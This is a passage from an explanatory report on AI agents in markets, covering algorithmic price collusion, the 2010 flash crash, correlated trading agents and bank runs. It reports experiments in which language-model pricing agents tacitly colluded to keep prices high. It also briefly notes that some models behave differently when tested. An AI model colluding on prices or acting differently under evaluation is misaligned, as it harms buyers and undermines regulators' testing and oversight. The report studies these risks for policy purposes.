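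The main weakness of these experiments as a guide to real markets is how long the programs took to learn. In a typical set-up, they needed 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would need about eight years, although the programs began to raise prices well before they finished learning. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one rival transfers poorly to another. When trained programs faced rivals they had not trained against, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

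Time is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of interactions can happen within days. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about trading agents for related reasons.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so rivals can see one another's prices. Pricing software that learns from results became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared the stations' margins (retail price minus wholesale price) before and after they adopted the software.

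No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain how in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

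Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious new manager might buy the software and also raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which makes adoption more likely but should not otherwise affect the station's margin. They chose the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software. A high share suggests that headquarters was helping stations to buy it, a decision that doesn't depend on any one station's manager. The method would fail if brands that promoted the software also changed something else at the same time, such as their general pricing policy.

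Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average. In areas with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted it than where none had. Where only some had adopted it, margins did not rise. This difference is the strongest sign that the software weakened competition, since a program that merely predicted demand better should also help a station whose rivals did not have one.

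An earlier draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) gives more detail on areas with two stations. When both stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38%, but the rise began only about a year later, which suggests that the programs had to learn. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A station that expects its rival to match every cut at once has little reason to cut its price.

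In a 2020 draft, Assad estimated that margins rose 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, compared with 38% in the 2021 version. The team also revised the list of behaviors it used to identify adopters, and the share of stations it classed as adopters fell from about 30% to 20%. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in every version margins rose only when all the competing stations had adopted.

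The price increase may have causes other than collusion. Software might help stations follow wholesale costs more closely or charge more when drivers are less sensitive to price. Either would explain the average increase, but not why prices didn't rise when only one rival adopted the software. Simple price matching fits better. If both stations' programs have fixed instructions to match any cut within minutes, neither station gains from cutting, and the programs don't have to learn anything. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law review article, argues that automated pricing can raise prices in competitive markets without collusion, and that one firm with a better program can start the increase. Drivers would pay more in any of these cases, but the right remedy would depend on the cause.

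The researchers also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same company's software, and they had no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any station brand or software firm. The programs they studied were not AI agents built on language models.

### How the wording of a prompt changed prices

Language models don't need the long training that made Calvano's programs impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a GPT-4 agent set prices for each of two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, an agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was also software, and the two agents could not communicate.

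The researchers tested two prompts, with 21 runs for each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged bolder experiments and included the line "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

A manager could have written either prompt without thinking of collusion, yet both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, the firms' joint profits came close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The extra information in the second prompt does not explain the difference, because when the researchers asked agents with each prompt whether pricing below the competitor sells more, all of them answered yes.

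The agents' notes offer a better explanation, because agents given the first prompt more often wrote plans to avoid a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. The effect is small, but it shows that the notes influenced the agents' prices.

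The agents did not behave as the two-shop game predicts in one further test, where the prompt stated that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. This should lower *d* and make undercutting more attractive, but the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. The instruction was vague about how much more to value earlier profit, but a firm can't rely on such a sentence to make its agent compete.

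Prices stayed above the competitive level even when Fish and colleagues repeated the first-prompt test in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before choosing a price. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and profits were 43% of the way.

### More sellers and different models

These experiments had only two sellers, both using the same model, and demand mostly stayed the same. A town may have four hardware shops whose software comes from four companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an October study, therefore ran markets with four sellers and models from four companies. Lee chose each company's cheapest model and switched its reasoning off or to the minimum. There were 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each. When all four sellers used the same model, the results differed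 widely:

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the possible gain from monopoly pricing |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

However, the GPT sellers did not compete. Their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers to benefit. Shoppers would be no better off than under collusion, but this looks like bad pricing rather than a successful strategy.

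In theory, high prices can last in a market with four sellers. In Lee's market, each seller earns 0.20 when all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 under ordinary competition. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34. By the same formula as for the two shops, *d* must be at least (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Finding a common price without talking is harder, but the Claude and Gemini sellers managed it.

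Overall, markets that mixed different models were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller used the same model. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the same-model average. Gemini tended to pull prices up because it opened with the highest price, while Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Prices failed to settle in any market with two GPT sellers.

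In mixed markets, the sellers that raised prices the most did not earn the most. DeepSeek made the largest profits, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The others priced a few cents below Gemini, which lowered its price only about one time in five when a seller newly undercut it. A competition authority that punished whichever firm led prices upwards would therefore miss the firms that gained the most.

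A separate study, *Institutional AI* (2026), had small models from OpenAI, xAI and Google act as pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. As Lee summarises the results, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An instruction not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

Differences in patience may matter more than differences in models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that collusion is harder to sustain when sellers put different weights on the future. In the two-shop game, if one shop has a *d* of 0.9 and the other 0.5, the second gains by undercutting, however patient the first is. Real firms often differ in this way, such as when one urgently needs cash.

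Other objections remain largely untested with language models. Real costs change, and a seller may not know whether a rival cut its price to win customers or because its costs fell. New firms also enter the market. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller come and go at random, their programs' profit gain fell below 60%, and many undercuts became profitable. A run of 200 or 300 periods is too short to show whether high prices would last for years.

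There is no public evidence yet that language models have raised prices in a real market through tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Such tools are too new to have produced much public data. If collusion did spread, it would not be systemic in the narrow sense, because shops would go on selling. But it could cost buyers a great deal if one popular model kept prices high in thousands of local markets at once.

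### Why the law looks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between rivals, not high prices as such. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices". Investigators therefore look for meetings, emails and phone calls. A shop that sees its rival's price and decides alone to match it has not broken these rules.

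There are sensible reasons for this. High prices can result from high costs or strong demand, so punishing them would also punish innocent firms. It is also hard to write a workable order against tacit collusion, because a court can hardly tell a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Finally, as Calvano and colleagues point out, authorities have regarded tacit collusion between people as very difficult to achieve. Software undermines this last reason but not the other two.

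Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm which adopts pricing software on its own initiative would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the programs then learn to collude. The firm may not know that its software is colluding. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, and it replied that it would not. Several merchants could each receive that assurance, use the same model in good faith and end up with collusive prices.

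Agents that can exchange messages may leave more familiar evidence. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models colluded through such messages. An investigator could treat the messages as a record of an agreement, but would still have to establish whether the firms were responsible for what their agents wrote.

One proposed response is to test the software itself. An authority could place a suspected program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program retaliates. Nobody could do this with a human manager. Clark and Ershov add that a program's pricing rules are specified in its code, so authorities could identify harmful rules and prohibit them. Inspecting code works less well for language models. GPT-4's code contains no rule for avoiding price wars, and changing a few words in the prompt changes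 the prices it sets. Lee's results suggest that those prices would also depend on which models the rivals use. An authority would have to test many combinations of prompts and models, and repeat the tests after each update.

In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department argued that a firm cannot have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. This warning may persuade firms to monitor their agents, but tacit collusion would still not be an agreement.

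### RealPage and the pooling of rivals' data

The law offers more grounds for action when competitors send their private data to the same software company. RealPage, a US firm, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against it, claiming that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher rents. Clark and Ershov compare such an arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and the landlords as the spokes. Information can pass between competitors through the hub even if they never speak to each other.

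The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. They alleged that landlords had given the company confidential lease information, including the rents tenants actually paid, and that RealPage used it to advise competing landlords. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, train its models only on lease data at least 12 months old, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. In a separate class action by tenants, Greystar and other landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million. Because these cases ended in settlements, they did not establish when shared pricing software amounts to an illegal agreement.

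A case about Las Vegas hotels suggests where courts may draw the line between lawful and unlawful use of shared pricing software. Guests sued several hotel operators in January 2023 for using the same program, Rainmaker. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2025. The hotels had each bought the software independently and could reject its recommendations, and the guests had not shown that it passed confidential data from one hotel to another.

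If the two coffee-grinder shops use independent agents, each agent can use the rival's public price but not its costs, stock or sales, and has to predict the rival's reactions from past prices. If both shops send their private data to one supplier, that supplier can estimate how many customers each would lose by charging more and recommend a higher price to both. Prices can then rise without either shop's program learning to punish undercutting. This arrangement also involves contracts and data transfers that a court can examine and restrict.

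The RealPage settlement restricts the data pricing software can use. The GPT-4 agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues used only public prices and their own firms' results, so the same restriction would not have affected them.

Rivals that use the same general-purpose model fall between these two cases. They share a supplier, but the supplier does not necessarily pass one firm's information to another. Fish and colleagues made sure that the model's developer did not train on their agents' queries, because such training could have passed information indirectly between the sellers. They leave open whether training could do this in practice. If an AI company trained its models on merchants' conversations about prices, it would start to resemble the hub in the RealPage case, even if no merchant had intended to share anything.

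## The 2010 flash crash and AI trading agents

Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after competing stations had adopted pricing software, but trading software can do damage much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, then regained most of the loss within half an hour. The programs involved did not use language models, so they were not AI agents. But the flash crash is the best-documented case of a market breaking down while most of its software worked as designed.

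The main account of that afternoon is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published it that September.

### A sale with no price limit

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

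At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which reporters later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used an automated program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, when the company had also taken price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

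The program sells a fixed share of the volume, so if 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 900 in the next, and if 50,000 do, it sells 4,500. A busy market can usually absorb more selling, which makes this approach look cautious. But volume can also rise when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and it is then a poor measure of how many people want to buy.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then began selling, often to one another, to reduce their risk. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-Mini trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume led the fund's program to sell faster.

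By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. A safety system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-Minis trade, then stopped trading for five seconds because the next orders could have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose, even though the program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms had set their software to pause after a sharp price move so staff could check for faulty data or excessive losses. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms paused or cut back at about the same time that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that firms posted at absurd prices because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had traded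 at about $40 but briefly sold for one cent.

### Where the trillion dollars went

The trillion dollars often said to have been wiped out in the flash crash was a brief fall in market value, which is each company's latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. When a few investors sell at a low price, the measured value of every share falls, including the millions that nobody tried to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., shares worth about $56 billion changed hands, and more than 98% of them sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest but only 3.2% at the close, so most of the trillion came back the same day.

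Some investors lost money. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds because their prices were at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Trades below that threshold stood, so an investor whose broker had automatically sold at half price had to accept the loss. The market for those securities had stopped working for a matter of minutes, so the episode counts as systemic even though it did little lasting damage.

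### The dispute over the cause

The CME objected to the focus on the fund's sale, noting that the orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran and that more than half of them were filled while prices were rising. The regulators' figures fit the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by the time of the pause. But those 35,000 contracts were worth almost $2 billion, and they reached a market that was running out of buyers. The order could still have contributed to the crash, even though the CME's argument shows it was not the only cause.

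In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) compared trading on 6 May with the three days before, using records of individual E-Mini trades. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. Their programs had not malfunctioned, but behaviour that had been harmless earlier in the week added to the fall once someone was selling on a large scale.

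In 2015 the dispute turned to Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, when British police arrested him. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to give a false impression of supply. He pleaded guilty the following year. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) considered it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, and concluded that the nervous market and the fund's badly executed sale were enough to cause it. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it is more worrying than blaming a criminal because it means lawful trading was enough to cause the crash.

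US regulators responded mainly by strengthening the rules that pause or limit trading. The market-wide halt in force in 2010 required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow, and a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have triggered it. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes near the end of the day. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Separate limits keep each share's price within a moving band. Regulators also banned stub quotes and required brokers to run automatic risk checks before sending orders to an exchange.

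### Why shared models matter

In 2010, trading programs from many firms acted alike because their designers had made similar choices about when to cut risk. Running on the same model could also make AI agents act alike.

Suppose *n* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors have a typical size, or spread, of *s* (the standard deviation). The correlation *r* measures how far any two agents err together, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error, which is its spread squared, is the mean over all *n*² ways of pairing an agent with an agent, including itself. The *n* pairings of an agent with itself contribute *s*² each, and the other *n*(*n* − 1) contribute *rs*² each. The variance is therefore

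[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²]/*n*² = *s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*).

With 1,000 agents and no correlation, the average error has a spread of 0.03*s*. If each agent is typically wrong by $5 about a $100 share, their average is typically wrong by about 16 cents. With a correlation of 0.3, the spread is 0.55*s*, or about $2.74, which is roughly what three independent agents would achieve. Adding more agents barely helps, because the second term does not shrink as *n* grows.

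The same formula applies to orders. Suppose each agent is as likely to buy as to sell, and its order has a standard deviation of $10,000. If the agents are independent, most of their orders cancel out, and other traders typically have to absorb about $320,000. With a correlation of 0.3, they have to absorb about $5.5 million, 17 times as much, although no agent trades more than before. If the agents are selling on an afternoon when buyers are already scarce, prices can fall a long way.

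The 0.3 is only an illustration, since the correlation among real trading agents is unknown and probably varies. As with the 10,000 shopping agents that all fail on the same rare day, a shared flaw may stay hidden until an unusual event triggers it. A regulator that measured *r* in calm conditions would then underestimate the danger.

Agents can also act alike because they read the same information. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow lost more than 140 points within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the AP denied the story. Automated traders that scanned headlines probably contributed to the fall. A language model should be better at judging whether such a post is plausible, but if it misclassifies a false post as true, every fund that uses the model may trade on the same error.

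### How much trading agents do today

Few financial firms let AI agents trade alone. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October, is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK financial markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions under predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for some actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement.

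Most of these agents write code or help with office work. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *Three Concerns About AI Trading* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, which relays a Financial Times report.

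The survey is good evidence that autonomous agents are rare among the firms that answered, but weaker evidence about the market, because firms described their own systems and the results are percentages of firms, not of trades. Two large trading firms with autonomous agents could matter far more than two small insurers with them. Whether an agent is autonomous is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the program that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts had been an agent, it would have belonged in the survey's rule-following group.

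Firms already depend heavily on outside suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Sharing a cloud provider does not prove that firms' trades would be correlated, because two funds can rent computers from the same company and still run different models. ifeng also reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems well, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. Many firms may therefore not know how much they have in common with their competitors.

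### What the Bank of England is worried about

For more than a year, officials at the Bank have held that trading agents are not yet a systemic risk but could become one quickly. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The possible risks he named included herding and closer links between important markets, such as the UK government bond market. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, made much the same judgment in an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She added that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI.

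Breeden gave more detail in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. If agents began to trade and responded alike to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets were already under stress. The danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from what their firms or the public wanted. She concluded that supervisors must ask both whether each firm uses its models well and "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours".

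In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech about trading programs built on neural networks, Hall worried that such programs could make markets more correlated and less resilient, and that they might learn that making a shock worse can be profitable. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Liquidity, meaning other traders' readiness to buy and sell, vanished in the 2010 crash, whereas collusion could continue for years without causing a crash.

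The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes agents as increasingly sophisticated and says recent incidents showed how hard agents are to control, both individually and in groups. The committee still considers their use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wants safeguards to increase with the authority firms give their agents, and accepts that markets could suffer even if each agent did what its owner intended. It also fears that agents could speed up withdrawals of bank deposits.

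None of these warnings is based on a case of language-model agents disrupting a real market. Officials are extrapolating from older software and human investors, which is reasonable for herding. The same Bank of England report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. When some of them reduced their positions this autumn, they apparently helped to push up French borrowing costs, though other markets were little affected. Investors can herd without AI agents, and it is not yet known whether agents would make it worse.

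### Project Logos and other simulated markets

The Bank is trying to answer that question with simulations. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a simulated market that BIS is building jointly with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In this market, software acts as portfolio managers, who decide how to divide a fund's money between investments. Some managers follow simple fixed rules, and others are agents built on language models. The researchers will compare how the two kinds interpret information, move money and respond to constraints over time.

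Suppose the simulated market receives news of a bank's unexpected loss. A rule-based manager might sell any share that has fallen by 10%, so its behavior is predictable. A language-model manager reads the news and may sell, wait or buy more. The researchers can give 50 such managers the same news and count how many make the same choice. They can then change the model, the instructions or the severity of the loss and run the market again. They want to know what makes decisions more or less correlated, whether stress amplifies the effect, and which interventions help.

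The project has no results yet. BIS listed it as ongoing in June, and the Bank was still working on it in late November. It simulates portfolio managers' decisions about what to own, but the flash crash depended on how quickly orders reached the market and how many buyers were waiting. The simulation could show agents choosing to sell at the same time without showing how far the price would fall.

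*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes a simulation that comes closer to the second problem. It has an order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell, and orders can be partly filled when there are too few offers on the other side. The traders are language models with different strategies, information and starting wealth, and they explain each decision in words. They followed their assigned strategies consistently, which is encouraging for a firm that wants its agent to follow instructions and suggests that agents built on the same model need not all trade alike. But the fund's trading program in 2010 also followed its instructions consistently, and those instructions were bad.

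Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy objectives into the agents' goals. A fund could, for instance, tell its agent to earn a good return but avoid selling heavily into a falling market. Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that such instructions would work. *Institutional AI* found that an instruction not to collude failed to reduce collusion, whereas outside enforcement did reduce it. An agent that holds back while its rivals sell also gets a worse price, so each fund has a reason to drop the instruction unless every fund has the same duty.

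### Halts and kill switches

Breeden suggested that markets might need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. An exchange can use a circuit breaker without knowing who is selling or why, because it is triggered by the price. A kill switch turns off particular programs, so someone has to know which orders come from them.

Human approval of each trade cannot replace either. During the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, so a person would have had to review almost 2,000 a second. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do.

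The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the strongest argument for circuit breakers, but it worked under favourable conditions. Most of the market had no reason to think that large US companies had lost a twentieth of their value that afternoon, so traders were willing to buy once the selling stopped. If agents with the same mistaken view controlled most of the money, they would still try to sell five seconds later. A halt would then have to last long enough for people to find the mistake and overrule the agents, probably minutes or hours.

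Later experience with halts is mixed. The 15-minute US halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. On 24 August 2015, however, the limits on individual securities triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in one day, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and abandoned it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics argued that investors had rushed to sell before the halt could lock them in. Software that can calculate how close the market is to a threshold might sell even faster.

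An AI kill switch could also remove buyers from the market. Agents that sell too much may share a model with agents that are buying, and an authority that turned off every agent built on that model would stop both. The second half of the flash crash shows the danger, since the worst prices appeared after many firms' software had paused at once. It would be safer to turn agents off in stages, or to let them keep buying and limit only how fast they can sell. Either approach requires a record of which model produced each order, which exchanges generally do not have.

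### Testing for a crash in advance

In 2026 the Treasury Committee called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and accused them of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation. In her letter, she agreed that stress tests were valuable and pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and its work on simulated trading agents, but did not promise a separate AI test.

The most suitable tool may be what the Bank of England calls a system-wide exploratory scenario. An ordinary stress test assesses whether each bank would survive a given shock. In a system-wide exercise, the Bank asks many kinds of firm what they would do, tells them how others have reacted, and asks again. This can reveal that they all plan to sell to the same buyers. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources,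 that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise. One source said that nobody had decided yet, and the current exercise, on private markets, will not finish until 2027. The current exercise does include a fall in the value of AI companies, but this tests the effects of investors losing faith in AI, not the effects of AI making investment decisions.

AI agents could make such exercises more realistic, because a firm could put its actual agent through the same simulated crisis a thousand times, whereas a human trader can only guess how she would behave. The results might not last, though, because a new prompt or a model update can change what the agent does, as with pricing agents. Breeden also mentions evidence that some models behave differently when tested. A useful test would need to include agents from many firms at once, each running on its firm's real instructions.

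### Whether varied agents would steady a market

Agents could also make markets calmer, because they need not panic and copy one another as human investors do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had used with finance professionals. Each player received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what previous players had done. The models relied more on their own hints than the professionals had and were less inclined to follow the crowd, although the researchers could induce them to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit.

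The game gave each player a different hint, but agents reading the same news may not have different information. Still, the game suggests that the danger depends on how firms set up their agents as well as on the technology. An agent told to buy undervalued shares may trade with one told to follow trends even if both run on the same model, as Lopez-Lira's traders could.

The correlation formula gives a rough idea of how much a variety of models could help. Suppose 1,000 agents run on five models, with 200 agents on each, and errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a model and none between models. The spread of the average error is 0.25*s*, compared with 0.55*s* if all the agents run on one model. If the correlation between models is 0.1 instead of zero, the spread is 0.38*s*, and much of the benefit is lost.

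Some correlation between models is likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. These were exam-style questions, so the figure can't simply be used as *r* in a stock market. But a regulator could not assume that models from five different suppliers would make independent decisions.

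Differences between traders may also disappear during a crash, when they matter most. In 2010 the fund, the high-frequency traders and the firms that paused had different strategies, but nearly all had rules for cutting risk when prices moved sharply. Agents with different models and different views of a company could have similar rules, because the risk managers who set them had learned from the same past crises. A market benefits most from investors who are able to buy while others are selling, such as pension funds that can hold investments for decades. Agents could help those investors to spot a mistaken price and act on it within seconds, provided that the agents' owners had authorised them in advance to buy in a falling market.

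## AI agents and bank runs

AI agents could help customers withdraw their money during a bank run faster than they ever have. When investors rush to sell a share, its price falls until someone wants to buy, but a bank deposit has no price that can adjust this way. The bank owes every customer the full balance on demand until its cash runs out, so customers who fear the bank will fail gain by withdrawing early.

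### Why a sound bank can fail

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains that banks let depositors withdraw at any time but make loans that they cannot sell quickly at a high price. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows that this mismatch can bring down a bank even when its loans are good.

Suppose 100 customers deposit $1,000 each. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000, which will bring in $88,000 after a year. If it has to sell the loans quickly, it gets only 60 cents on the dollar. In a normal year 20 customers need their money early, and the cash covers them. The other 80 wait and share the $88,000, so they get $1,100 each instead of $1,000.

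If all 100 customers ask for their money at once, the bank can pay out only $68,000, with $20,000 from cash and $48,000 from selling every loan. The first 68 customers get their $1,000 and the last 32 get nothing. A customer who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, even if she knows the loans are good. Economists call both the run and the outcome without a run equilibria, because in neither can any customer do better by acting differently alone.

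The point at which waiting stops paying depends on how many customers leave. If *w* customers withdraw, and *w* is at least 20, each customer who waits gets

1.1 × [80 − (*w* − 20)/0.6]/(100 − *w*)

thousand dollars. That is $1,007 if 29 customers withdraw but $995 if 30 do. Once customers expect 30 withdrawals, the rest have a reason to join in.

The bank gets only 60 cents because it has to sell in a hurry. If it had a few weeks to find buyers and got 95 cents, it could lose 70 of its 100 customers before waiting became the worse choice. Slow customers protect a bank mainly by giving it this time. They don't follow financial news or don't think moving their savings is worth an afternoon. Their waiting helps everyone else but puts their own savings at risk, since patient or slow customers may receive nothing in a run, as Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* points out.

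One remedy Diamond and Dybvig studied is for the bank to announce in advance that it will stop paying after the 20th withdrawal. It would then never have to sell loans cheaply, and customers who can wait would have no reason to hurry. This works less well when nobody knows how many people will need money, according to *Diamond and Dybvig (1983)* (Beyond Microfoundations, 2011). If 35 customers have urgent bills, 15 of them can't withdraw the money to pay. Government deposit insurance can do better, because it removes the reason to run while letting the bank keep paying customers who need money.

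### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to over $211 billion in 2021. On March 9, 2023, its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Its managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

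The run on Silicon Valley Bank took hours, whereas the runs of 2008 took days, and the Fed's review points to social media as a cause, according to PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*. No AI agents were involved in the run.

Unlike the sound bank of the theory, Silicon Valley Bank had managed the risk of rising interest rates badly. Its depositors also had more reason to run than most. The bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits, as the law firm Shearman's *The Regulatory Post-Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes. Many of its customers were young companies in one industry, so they were likely to hear the same news and react in the same way, much as agents built on one model might.

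The fear then spread to First Republic, another Californian bank. Eleven large banks deposited $30 billion there to steady it, but its shares still fell 57% in one week in April, after it revealed how much its customers had withdrawn.

People with phones can already empty a large bank in about a day. Agents could shorten that to minutes, and they could withdraw money for customers who would otherwise have done nothing. The second change may matter more, because a bank's survival depends on how many customers stay.

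### Barr's warning

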